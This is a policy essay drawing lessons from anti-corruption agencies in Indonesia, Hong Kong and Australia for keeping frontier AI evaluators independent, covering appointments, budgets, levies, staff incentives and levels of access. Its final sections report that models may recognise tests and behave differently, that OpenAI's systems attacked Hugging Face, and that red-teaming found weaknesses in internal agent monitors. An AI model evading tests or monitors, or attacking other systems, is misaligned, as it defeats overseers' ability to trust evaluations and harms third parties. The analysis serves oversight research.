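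The clearest case counts are for sting operations, in which investigators catch people paying or taking a bribe. Nicola and Rohman cite figures from the campaign group Indonesia Corruption Watch: 30 stings in 2018, 21 in 2019, 7 in 2020 and 6 in 2021. The same group counted 62 cases with 155 suspects in 2019, 15 cases with 75 suspects in 2020, and 32 cases with 115 suspects in 2021. The newspaper *Kompas* published much larger numbers, falling from 718 in 2019 to 477 in 2020 and 137 in 2021. *Kompas* presumably counted something different, and it published its figures in mid-September 2021, so its last number does not cover a full year. All of these figures were lower in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019, but by different amounts, and between 2020 and 2021 the numbers of cases and suspects rose while the sting and *Kompas* figures fell.

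The pandemic is one rival explanation. It reached Indonesia in March 2020 and must have made surveillance, travel and probably bribery harder. But it can't account for the whole decline. The KPK counted ten stings in 2022 and eight in 2023, still far below the level before the law.

Firli's leadership is a more serious alternative explanation for the drop in stings, because he took office at almost the same time as the law took effect. He and two of his four deputies said publicly that stings were not a powerful way to fight corruption, so the number of stings might have dropped under the old law too. Stings also stayed rare after the court removed the board's veto, which suggests that the veto was not the main obstacle.

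Firli's own conduct did further damage. The board reprimanded him in 2020 for using a luxury helicopter, and in late 2023 the police named him as a suspect in the alleged extortion of a minister. In *Kompas* surveys, the share of people with a good image of the KPK fell from 76.5% in October 2019, just after the law passed, to 47.5% in December 2023. The December survey came just after the police named Firli, so the law is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

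Some evidence also favours the KPK. In 2020 it arrested two serving ministers, and the 2023 assessment still rated its conviction rate and its investigations of influential people as good. Transparency International Indonesia is also not a neutral judge, because it wants the government to reverse the 2019 changes.

The KPK probably became much weaker, and politicians probably caused much of the decline. The evidence can't separate the effects of the new law from those of the new chairman. The distinction may not matter much to anyone designing an overseer, because the same politicians controlled both.

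### Single terms and cross-party vetoes

There is also evidence from Australia, a less hostile setting. For her 2026 study, Yee-Fui Ng, a legal scholar at Monash University, interviewed 58 people from all nine Australian jurisdictions, including 23 current or former commissioners and deputies, six former state premiers, nine current or former members of parliament and four inspectors who oversee commissions. She looked for themes in the interviews, compared them with parliamentary reports and other records, and checked her early findings with the commissioners at a meeting.

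The study is good evidence of how commissioners experience pressure. It does not measure whether commissions with stronger protections catch more corruption, and commissioners have an obvious interest in recommending protection for commissioners. Their accounts are also mixed. Ng reports that everyone she interviewed thought the commissions were robustly independent in practice, yet one former commissioner had once calculated that about half of Australia's commissioners had left "in bitter circumstances", nearly always after a political investigation.

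She recommends a single seven-year term. A commissioner who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please the government in the hope of a second term. Most Australian commissioners already serve one term of five to seven years. Paul Brereton, then head of the federal commission, preferred seven because other independent officials, such as the director of public prosecutions, commonly serve that long. Robert Redlich, a former head of Victoria's commission, saw advantages in a brief term because it pushes a commissioner to get things done. The case may be different for deputies, one of whom argued that their terms should be renewable so that somebody experienced is there when a new commissioner arrives.

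A single term does not stop a government from getting rid of someone early. New South Wales once replaced its sole commissioner, Megan Latham, with a panel of three, which abolished her job without the government having to dismiss her. A former commissioner from elsewhere described this to Ng as punishment.

Ng also recommends that a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties should make the appointment or be able to veto it. In Queensland, such a committee has drawn up a shortlist and interviewed the finalists. In Victoria, the Attorney-General's panel picks one person, whom the committee can approve or veto. Tim Read, a Victorian member of parliament, told her that the committee never learns who else applied, so it would probably reject only someone clearly unsuitable. A veto is more useful if the committee can compare the candidates.

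Western Australia shows how a veto can fail. Its commissioners can serve more than one term, and the government tried to reappoint John McKechnie after he completed a five-year term. The opposition blocked him, and the post stayed vacant for 15 months. In 2021 the government, which by then controlled both houses, passed a law that appointed McKechnie by name. Steve Thomas, a state MP, told Ng that he had no problem with McKechnie personally but thought the method "fairly blunt".

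Both sides could claim to be defending the commission, the government by trying to fill a vacancy and the opposition by using a power the law gave it. A single-term limit would have avoided this dispute, since McKechnie could not have been a candidate. But it would not have stopped a government with enough votes from changing the commission's governing law, as Indonesia's parliament had changed the KPK's in 2019.

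### Who picks an AI company's evaluator

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and can presumably choose another when the contract ends. This is a weaker arrangement for appointments than Singapore's, because the company chooses who will investigate it, whereas Singapore's Prime Minister has a say in choosing someone who mostly investigates other people.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, opposes letting AI companies judge themselves. Writing in *Fortune* after hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Their objection applies almost as well to an evaluator that a company picks and can remove. The evaluator might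 find something the company would rather hide, but it can keep looking only as long as the company lets it stay.

A company may never need to remove an evaluator to influence the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is assessing a company that has offered him a job. He writes a favourable evaluation because he worries that the company will otherwise neither hire him nor invite him back. The example is a caricature, but the incentive is real. A single term removes the same incentive for an Australian commissioner, but an evaluator on short contracts could face it several times a year.

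Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks each company to take in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Several evaluators would be harder to influence than one. But Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's separate independence standard cannot stop evaluators' hope of future access from affecting their current work, and this seems right as long as the company decides which evaluators to invite back.

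In reply, developers mainly cite expertise. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and consider people from frontier labs well suited to evaluating models. The dispute already extends to investigators' personal ties. METR, a leading evaluator, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier labs.

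The point about expertise is fair. Hong Kong's Commissioner of Police made it about his own force in 1973, and Blair-Kerr accepted it. But it is a reason for evaluators to hire people from AI companies, not for a company to choose its evaluator. A company does have a legitimate interest in refusing someone who might leak its models or work for a rival. It could have a right to object on those grounds, with an outside body deciding whether the objection is reasonable.

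Some developers have accepted part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Such a law could ensure that a company has an evaluator, but the evaluator's independence would still depend on who made the appointment.

Hadfield's own solution leaves some of that choice with the company. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast episode, explains it, approved private certifiers would check that companies were meeting safety standards and report to the government and the public. Companies that chose to take part and met the standards would get some protection from liability. Government approval should keep out the worst certifiers, but companies could still prefer the most lenient of the rest. (Hadfield has ties of her own. Hadfield (2026) lists on her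 CV a part-time research post at Google and an advisory role at Fathom, the organisation that Freedman runs.)

The three main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which would take the choice of overseer away from the company and give the president a large say in it. The president nominates the Commerce Secretary and can dismiss them at any time, and the secretary controls the department's units. This arrangement has the advantage of freeing the overseer from the companies it tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors.

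The regulator would, however, be in roughly the same position as the KPK since 2019. The comparison is only moderately strong, because the KPK investigates the government itself and a president has less to fear from tests of a private company. But a president may still prefer certain test results. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and a regulator's head who wanted to keep the job might act on that preference.

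A president could also turn the regulator against a company that had fallen out of favour. Nicola and Rohman found that the KPK's leaders treated politicians from the ruling group leniently and pursued others over the objections of their own investigators. The leaders pressed staff to escalate a case about Jakarta's Formula E race, although the investigators thought the evidence was insufficient. An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars could do at least as much damage by enforcing the rules selectively.

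An independent commission could follow Ng's recommendations more closely. Each commissioner would serve one long term, a bipartisan committee would approve them, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct. The commission would assign evaluators to companies, which could not remove them. The Australian support for this design is mainly reasoning, since nobody has shown that it produces better investigations.

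An AI overseer would be harder to protect from dismissal in the United States, where commissioners may have less security than a statute appears to give them. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions while they were still suing to keep their jobs, although federal statutes restricted their dismissal. A single term would still help, because a commissioner who cannot be reappointed has one less reason to please the president.

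## Who pays for oversight, and who does the work

A government that cannot dismiss an anti-corruption commissioner can still cut the agency's budget until it has too few investigators. This requires no new law, and because governments trim budgets every year for ordinary reasons, outsiders can seldom tell whether a cut is meant as punishment. Salaries make up about 80% of the budget of Hong Kong's ICAC. At an agency like that, a cut soon reduces the number of staff, and some investigations are then delayed or never opened.

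### How a budget can discipline an agency

The Audit Office of New South Wales' *The effectiveness of the financial arrangements and management practices* (2020) concluded that the way the state funded its own ICAC and three other watchdogs threatened their independence. Cabinet settled the budgets in private, and the agencies had no way to challenge the result. Parliament voted on the money but never saw what the agencies had asked for.

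The government withheld some of the money that Parliament had approved for the agencies by applying "efficiency dividends", the routine savings it demanded of ordinary departments. Its officials argued that the annual budget law gave the money to the Premier and set only a maximum for each agency, so the Premier could pass on less. Crawford thought the law could also support the opposite reading, because these agencies answer to Parliament and may have to investigate a Premier.

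An agency that ran short of money during the year could ask only the Premier's department for more. In 2019–20 the department gave the ICAC A$2.5 million for a public inquiry that had come up after the budget. The department had no criteria for deciding such requests, and the ICAC might have to investigate it. The department told Crawford it considered these risks "more theoretical than real".

The government may have been right about its own conduct. Crawford found a weakness in the system but did not conclude that the government had used money to punish the ICAC. Ng goes further, writing that the ICAC suffered severe cuts after it revealed Premier Gladys Berejiklian's relationship with a politician under investigation. But the cut she gives a figure for, which would have left the ICAC A$4 million short, dates from 2019, before the relationship became public in October 2020. Most of the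 people Ng interviewed said their budgets were stable, though some feared that a future government might use funding against them.

The fear can matter even if no government acts on it. A commissioner considering an expensive inquiry into a minister knows that the minister's colleagues will decide whether to fund it.

A government can also leave an agency underfunded by giving it more work without more money. Stephen O'Bryan, a former head of Victoria's commission, told Ng that towards the end of his term there was talk of requiring it to investigate certain complaints about the police. He said these would have swamped its other investigations without a much larger budget. The same could happen to an AI regulator if lawmakers required it to review every incident report and model update but paid for only a few reviews. This inference is fairly strong because it assumes only that staff time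 is limited.

### What Hong Kong spends, and what others spend

The Hong Kong Government's *Head 72 — Independent Commission Against Corruption* budgets HK$1,413 million for the ICAC in 2026–27, 1.1% more than the year before. *Leadership and culture in combating corruption* puts Hong Kong's population at 7.48 million, so the agency costs about HK$189 (US$24) per resident a year. It will have 1,549 posts by March 2027, one for every 4,800 people, and 1,240 of them are in operations. In March 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the ICAC had a vacancy rate of 7% but would keep its strict entry requirements.

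Hong Kong's ICAC is losing 24 posts this year, a cut of 1.5%. The government as a whole is shrinking by 2.6%, according to The Star's *Which Hong Kong government departments get budget boosts while others face cuts?* (2026), so the agency is being cut slightly less than the government it oversees.

New South Wales has about 8.5 million people, and its ICAC budgeted for expenses of A$53 million in 2025–26. That is roughly A$6 per person, less than a fifth of Hong Kong's figure. The gap overstates how much more Hong Kong spends on comparable work, because its agency also investigates bribery between private companies and runs a large public education programme, while New South Wales has a separate watchdog for its police.

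*Anti-Corruption Agencies in Four Asian Countries* (Quah 2007) lists six preconditions for an effective agency, including adequate staff and money, and a government committed to curbing corruption. Thailand's and South Korea's agencies had fewer staff and less money than Hong Kong's and Singapore's, and were less effective. But a government that wants its agency to succeed will probably both fund it well and let it work, so the comparison cannot show how much the money achieved on its own.

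A large staff lets an agency respond to a surge in complaints. After the deadly fire at Hong Kong's Wang Fuk Court, corruption complaints about building renovation rose sharply. *Building renovation corruption complaints spike 1.5 times after Tai Po fire* (Ma, 2026) reports that the ICAC doubled the number of investigators handling them to 100. Few AI evaluators could spare 50 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI had far less. Together, the specialised bodies probably employed a few hundred people on frontier AI, well below the number the ICAC employs for one city.

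These numbers do not show how many evaluators the world needs. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and software can run many of the tests. But in a small organisation, one lost contract or a few resignations can end a whole line of work.

### The New South Wales reform

In May 2020 the New South Wales ICAC asked for an independent "budget assessor", an expert whom Parliament's presiding officers might appoint to judge how much money the commission needed. The state instead took a milder approach in August 2024, when the Treasurer issued NSW Treasury's *TD24-12 Charter of Independence for NSW integrity agencies* (2024). Parliament passed an accompanying law the following month.

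Five watchdog agencies now send their funding requests to a specialist unit in the Treasury. Before Cabinet's spending committee meets, the Treasury must show each agency the advice it plans to give. The agency can reply or write its own advice, which the Treasury must pass on unaltered. After the committee decides, the Treasurer must tell the agency and a parliamentary committee how much the agency will receive, and give reasons if the amount differs from the request. The parliamentary committee has three months to report on the budget, and the Treasurer then has three months to respond.

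The five agencies no longer go to the Premier's department for extra money. According to the NSW Government's *Reforms strengthen integrity agency independence* (2024), the state set aside A$20 million for their urgent and unexpected needs. The Treasurer still decides who gets it, but the parliamentary committee receives a copy of each request and decision.

So ministers still make the decision, but with much less privacy than before. Some of the new protections are also weak. Under the Treasurer's directive, officials must "take account of" the government's policy of exempting these agencies from efficiency dividends, but a later government could presumably change that policy without a vote in Parliament.

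The ICAC received everything it asked for in the first budget under the new rules, so that budget was an easy test of them. Even so, the parliamentary committee complained in NSW Parliament's *Appropriation for the services of the Independent Commission Against Corruption* (2025) that the Treasurer's notice was hard to understand, because it gave a single figure for the budget effect of 13 proposals and didn't describe them. The notice was dated 30 June, the day before the financial year began, and the committee reported in September. A committee that reports this late can hardly change the current year's budget, although it can still embarrass the government.

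Meanwhile, the ICAC's workload had grown beyond what its funding request covered. Of its 21 investigations in August 2025, 14 had begun between February and June, and NSW ICAC (2025) warned that it would probably have to apply for some of the emergency money.

Letting Parliament decide the ICAC's budget would not remove the conflict of interest, because the ICAC investigates members of parliament as well as ministers. The Law Society of NSW (2026) objects for this reason to letting the parliamentary committee set the budget or even recommend one. An outside assessor would avoid this conflict. Still, the reform looks better when compared with Victoria's system, where the overseeing committee cannot see the information behind funding decisions. In May 2026 that committee asked for reasons for those decisions and for regular independent reviews of each agency's basic funding (Parliament of Victoria,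 2026).

The duty to explain a budget cut would be the easiest rule to copy for an AI regulator. If Congress required the Commerce Department to publish what its AI testers had requested and why they received less, a company that lobbied to shrink their budget would at least have to do so where its critics could see. This inference is only moderately strong, because nobody has yet seen the New South Wales rules applied to a government that wanted to make a deep cut.

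### Staff who belong to someone else

An agency can have enough money and still not control its own staff. Queensland's Integrity Commissioner, who advises politicians and officials on ethics, was independent by statute, but the office's staff and finances belonged to the state's Public Service Commission. Nikola Stepanov, who held the post, told Ng that this caused conflict, including over resources as requests for advice rose. The state changed the arrangement only after she resigned.

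Borrowed investigators, like the police officers in Hong Kong's old anti-corruption office and at Indonesia's KPK, depend for their careers on the body that lent them, which gives that body influence over them. A developer would have similar influence over engineers it lent to an oversight body if they expected to return. It would have much less over engineers who had left the company for good.

### Rules for auditors whom the company pays

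Philanthropists and AI companies currently pay for most outside evaluation of frontier models. The White House accord will add to the companies' share.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules to limit the influence this gives a company. Like the AI Evaluator Forum, they oppose fees that depend on an audit's findings, and they oppose auditors doing other business, such as consulting, with the companies they audit. They want audit firms to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, to observe a cooling-off period. They also want contracts to follow standard terms, so that a company cannot choose an auditor for accepting less access or more secrecy.

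Many AI experts own shares in the companies they might audit, and excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. A lead auditor who owns a fund that holds the company's shares would have to disclose that indirect stake. But most former employees of a private company cannot quickly sell their shares. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic filed a draft for one in June.

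The rule on revenue is harder to apply. An auditor should avoid "material" dependence on one client, which means earning so much from that client that a reasonable observer would doubt the auditor's independence. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies, but they do not choose a number.

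An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its income from each one. To keep each developer's share below 10%, it would have to earn more than half of its income from other sources. It could do so by auditing smaller AI companies or with grants, but a strict limit would favour large general audit firms over specialists, who probably understand the models better.

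Brundage and colleagues accept that these rules would not stop an auditor from worrying about the next contract. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, or a levy on the whole industry. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress away from client payment by the end of 2026. The accord's signatories have instead agreed to hire their own auditors by that date.

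Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that would gain business if auditing grew. This is a reason to be cautious about their case for more audits, but less of a reason to doubt the independence rules, which would restrict their own employers.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

A company that can choose among evaluators may pick the most lenient, even if it pays none of them. This practice is called evaluator shopping. After two security incidents, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. METR takes no money from frontier labs, but Anthropic still chose which evaluator to ask.

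Anthropic itself proposed a remedy in June 2026, when it published a plan for federal regulation of the largest developers. Each would have six months from the rules taking effect to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that the plan would counter evaluator shopping with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the evaluator to publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports, and for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough money and access. The full framework also lists licensing evaluators among the jobs that federal law could take over from the states (Anthropic, 2026).

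Because companies are assigned an evaluator instead of choosing one, evaluators cannot gain clients by being lenient. Rating evaluators is meant to keep careless ones out of the pool, since a company has no way to avoid a bad evaluator it is assigned.

If developers' satisfaction counted towards an evaluator's rating, strict evaluators would score poorly, and developers would again be able to reward leniency, this time through ratings. It would be better to rate evaluators on how often they missed problems that later came to light, though serious failures may be too rare to support a ranking. The ban on financial ties also needs to define what counts as a tie. An evaluator's fee is itself a financial tie, so the ban must either exempt fees or require someone other than the developer to pay them.

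### A hypothetical: one large client or a levy

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has an income of $10 million, which pays for 40 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads. One developer provides $3 million of that income, enough to pay for 12 of the staff. A second body has the same income and number of staff, but its money comes from a compulsory levy on all developers, of which the same developer owes $3 million. Both bodies discover that the developer released a model without a safeguard it had promised.

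| | Evaluator with the 30% client | Body funded by the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Income at risk from the developer | $3 million at the next renewal | None this year, because the developer still owes its share |
| Likely reaction of other developers | Some may hire a gentler evaluator | They may lobby for a lower levy, but cannot leave |
| Other losses from publishing | Access to the developer's next model | Goodwill, and perhaps political support |

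Suppose the evaluator thinks that publishing would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%. Publishing then has an expected cost of half of $3 million, or $1.5 million a year, equal to six jobs. Softening the finding costs nothing at first, but it may cost a lot later if the model causes harm and the public learns what the evaluator knew, because an auditor without credibility has little to sell. That threat keeps many auditors honest, but it is distant and uncertain, while the renewal date is known.

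The levy removes most of this pressure, but some can return if the law sets it as a percentage of revenue. At 0.02%, developers with combined revenue of $50 billion would pay the $10 million, and the one under investigation, with revenue of $15 billion, would pay its $3 million. If the finding delays a product and cuts that developer's revenue by a third, the body loses $1 million, which gives it a small financial stake in the sales of the companies it checks. The law can prevent this by fixing the total at $10 million and dividing it among the developers, so that when one pays less the others pay more.

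Developers could still try to capture the levy in other places:

- They could lobby lawmakers to lower the total, or to leave it unchanged while the work grows.
- If an industry body collected the money, the largest payers might expect seats on its board and a say in what it investigated.
- A government that collected the levy could hold some of it back, as New South Wales did with money that Parliament had approved.
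- If the levy paid for private evaluators but each developer still chose its own, the lenient ones would keep getting the work.

The last of these means that a levy needs an assignment system. Assignment also works better with a levy, because a developer that pays its assigned evaluator directly can still dispute the fee.

The experience of anti-corruption agencies strongly supports separating whoever funds an overseer from those it investigates. It provides much less evidence about levies, since taxpayers fund the agencies described here. A levy would protect an AI overseer from yearly budget politics only if the law also let the overseer keep and spend the money without a minister's approval.

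### Pay, and the next job

Neither a levy nor an assignment system changes what an evaluator might earn by joining a developer. In the ICAC's budget, posts below the directorate average about HK$782,000 (US$100,000) a year at the midpoint of their pay scales. Its investigators can compare that with pay in the police and other public services. A public agency that evaluates AI competes for staff with companies that also pay in shares, which a government cannot offer.

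The size of the salary gap between labs and public evaluators is poorly documented. Brundage and colleagues describe the equity that experts hold and the shortage of qualified people, but they do not compare salaries. Public bodies have managed to hire some specialists, such as the UK institute's technical staff. Data on how long these specialists stay, and how many leave for the companies they tested, would be more useful for judging the risk than salary data.

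A ban on joining a developer soon after evaluating it would make evaluators less tempted to write a gentle report in the hope of a job. It would also make the work less attractive to the people an overseer most needs, especially if the overseer already pays less than developers do. For people moving from a developer to auditing, Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. They recognise that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor did all the real work, so they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings to make someone personally answerable for them.

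When evaluators leave to work for developers, an overseer could pay them a salary during the waiting period, which would cost little compared with the value of an honest report. If four of the hypothetical body's 40 staff left for developers each year, paying each of them for six months at $250,000 a year would cost $500,000, or 5% of its budget.

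## What powers and access investigators need

Even an independent, well-paid investigator needs evidence, and corruption leaves little of it. Kwok, a former head of operations at the ICAC, writes in *Investigating Corruption* that there is often no crime scene, fingerprint or eyewitness. Anyone who saw the bribe was probably involved in it, so a court has reason to doubt their testimony. Some officials hire lawyers and accountants to hide the money in offshore companies, and some threaten people who might talk.

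Chung writes in *Independence and Integrity of Judges, Prosecutors and Anti-Corruption Officials* that most ICAC investigations still start with a complaint from the public. A complaint rarely proves anything by itself, so investigators have to get the rest of the evidence from people who are reluctant to provide it.

### The ICAC's powers, in the order investigators use them

An investigation by Hong Kong's ICAC normally has a covert stage and an overt one. In the covert stage, investigators study bank accounts and company ledgers without approaching the suspect. If they find nothing, Kwok thinks they should normally close the case without an interview, since the suspect may be innocent. It is also a crime in Hong Kong to reveal details of an investigation before the ICAC has made arrests or searches. Journalists once called this a "press gag law".

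The powers themselves come mainly from the ICAC's own ordinance, the Prevention of Bribery Ordinance and a 2006 ordinance on surveillance:

- A judge can let investigators inspect bank accounts and company books if there are reasonable grounds to suspect bribery. The ICAC can apply without telling the account holder.
- With a judge's permission, the ICAC can order a suspect to list his property and spending in a sworn declaration. It can also order witnesses to answer questions on oath. Refusing without a good reason is a crime.
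- To tap a phone or plant a microphone in a private room, the ICAC needs approval from one of a small panel of judges, who must decide whether the intrusion is proportionate. A senior ICAC officer can approve milder surveillance, such as a recording by someone taking part in the conversation.
- Investigators can search a home or office with a warrant. A magistrate can also make a suspect surrender his passport, which would have been useful against Godber.
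- Investigators can arrest a suspect without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. They must release him or bring him before a magistrate within 48 hours.

Prosecutors in Hong Kong cannot use the contents of a tapped call in court, so a phone tap mainly provides leads. Kwok argues that such bans hamper major cases, and notes that American, Canadian and Australian courts accept this evidence. The ICAC also uses more traditional surveillance, and had more than 120 surveillance agents when Kwok wrote in the early 2000s.

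Judges control most of the intrusive powers. In Indonesia, however, a 2019 law let a board veto the KPK's wiretaps, and the president picked the board's first members. A judge may still refuse a good request, but has less to gain from protecting a minister than a board member picked by the president does.

An overseer of AI companies probably doesn't need to tap phones, because test results, training logs and staff messages already exist in writing. Requiring companies to keep these records, with a penalty for deleting them, could give the overseer much of the kind of evidence that investigators get from surveillance in a bribery case. This would work less well if staff learned to discuss awkward results only in person.

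### Unexplained wealth and the case against Godber

Section 10 of the Prevention of Bribery Ordinance helps investigators when they can trace an official's wealth but cannot find evidence of a bribe. It applies to current and former government officials. Prosecutors must prove what the official earned, and that he controlled property or kept up a standard of living out of proportion to those earnings. The official is then guilty unless he gives the court a satisfactory explanation, such as an inheritance. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

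Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime, while the defendant can stay silent. Critics of section 10 therefore argued that it violated the presumption of innocence. Hong Kong's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Attorney General v Hui Kin-hong* (1995). The court reasoned that prosecutors still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an official's wealth did not match his pay, and that the official knew best where his money came from.

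After the Commissioner of Police passed on information about Godber, investigators traced enough of his wealth to start the process under section 10 without having to identify a single bribe. But once he reached England, the section 10 offence was of little use, because English law had no equivalent and England would return him only for conduct that was also a crime there.

So the ICAC still needed evidence of a bribe. It got this from Ernest Hunt, a corrupt former police superintendent, and Cheng Hon-kuen, another superintendent. They said Cheng had paid Godber HK$25,000 for help getting a post in the Wan Chai district. British police arrested Godber in April 1974, and he returned to Hong Kong in January 1975 to face charges of bribery and conspiracy.

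Financial records had made Godber a suspect, but the bribery charge depended on testimony from insiders. Hong Kong still rewards such witnesses. Kwok describes a two-thirds sentence reduction for offenders who tell the ICAC everything and testify against their accomplices. The ICAC can hold them on its own premises, partly for their safety. The Secretary for Justice must consent before prosecutors can charge anyone with a bribery offence. Chung explains that when the ICAC wants to drop a case, a committee of mostly private citizens examines that decision.

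An AI regulator could borrow the reasoning behind section 10 without the prison sentence. Suppose a developer promises to run certain tests before every release. If the regulator showed that a model was on sale with no results on file, the developer would have to prove that it had run the tests. That seems fair, since the developer holds the records and nobody would go to prison. This works well for promises with definite content and a date, but not for vague ones.

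### Making witnesses answer

In an ordinary criminal case, people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them and can keep their lawyers' advice confidential. Many Australian anti-corruption commissions can override both rights. In exchange, the witness gets "use immunity", which stops prosecutors from using the compelled answers against them in a criminal trial.

For example, an official might admit in a compulsory hearing that she took money from a builder. The commission can use her admission in its investigation, but prosecutors would have to prove her guilt with other evidence. The commission learns what happened sooner, but prosecutors may be unable to convict her. This immunity generally does not protect a witness who lies to the commission.

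Ng recommends that all Australian commissions have these powers, and that they decide for themselves whether a claim of privilege is valid. She would also let the commissions override parliamentary privilege, which politicians in Tasmania have used to keep investigators away from their phones and laptops.

Civil libertarians object that an anti-corruption agency can force people to talk, search their private messages and ruin their reputations without a trial. John McMillan, the acting head of the commission in the Australian Capital Territory, told Ng that one useful technique is to seize the smartphone of everyone summoned to a hearing as they walk in, and download the contents. In 2021 Scott Morrison, then prime minister, called the New South Wales ICAC a "kangaroo court" over its treatment of Gladys Berejiklian.

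Use immunity can also fail in practice. A compelled answer may lead investigators to other evidence, and a prosecutor who reads it learns the defence in advance. In *Lee v The Queen* (2014), Australia's High Court overturned two convictions because prosecutors had received transcripts of the defendants' compelled evidence to the New South Wales Crime Commission, a separate body that investigates organised crime.

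Defenders of the commissions reply that gentler methods rarely uncover corruption, because the people involved work in secret. They also point to outside supervision. Iain Anderson, the federal ombudsman, reviews how several agencies use covert powers. He told Ng that he had seen no sign of deliberate overuse, though agencies could keep better records of their decisions. Everyone Ng interviewed agreed that commissions need strong coercive powers, but most of them had run, created or overseen a commission.

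The reply is fairly convincing about compelled answers, as long as someone enforces the limits on their use. It is less convincing about damage to reputations, because use immunity does not protect against bad publicity.

In an AI investigation, the objection would often be weaker, because the main target is a company and the likely penalty is a fine. American companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, although their employees can. But companies can keep legal advice confidential, and one that ran its safety reviews through its lawyers could try to withhold them. Congress could adopt the Australian exchange for employees, under which they would have to answer questions but prosecutors could not use the answers against them. Overriding legal confidentiality would be harder to justify, because executives might then stop asking lawyers whether a risky plan was legal.

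### A ladder of access to AI developers

Most people who check AI companies have no coercive power at all. What they can find depends on what the company lets them see, and the possibilities form a rough ladder:

| Access | What the evaluator sees | A violation it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety frameworks, risk reports and summaries of tests | The company missed a promised report or quietly dropped a commitment |
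| Queries to a model | How the model behaves in outside tests | The company released the model without a promised safeguard |
| Internal records and interviews | Files and staff that the company makes available | The company skipped a test or published a milder result than it found |
| Embedded evaluation | Training runs, internal tools and daily work | The company used a model internally without the promised monitoring |
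| Compelled testimony and records | Whatever a legal demand covers | Executives knew about a violation and hid it |

California's SB 53 mostly gives the public published documents, which can be accurate and still leave out a lot. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

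The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not see how close the estimate was to two. METR used the private data and reached a more worrying conclusion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

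Outside tests of a model don't depend on the company's wording. But evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests can miss dangers. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger may lie in the company's procedures, such as a monitor that doesn't cover every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

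Apollo Research argues that final tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless. Evaluators may also underestimate a product if they test the model alone. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

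Access to internal records, the next level, can be quite limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied on one internal document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. With a single document, an evaluator can test the company's reasoning but can hardly tell what the company left out. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) supports deeper access, because researchers with extensive access found weaknesses that documents alone would probably not have revealed.

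### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

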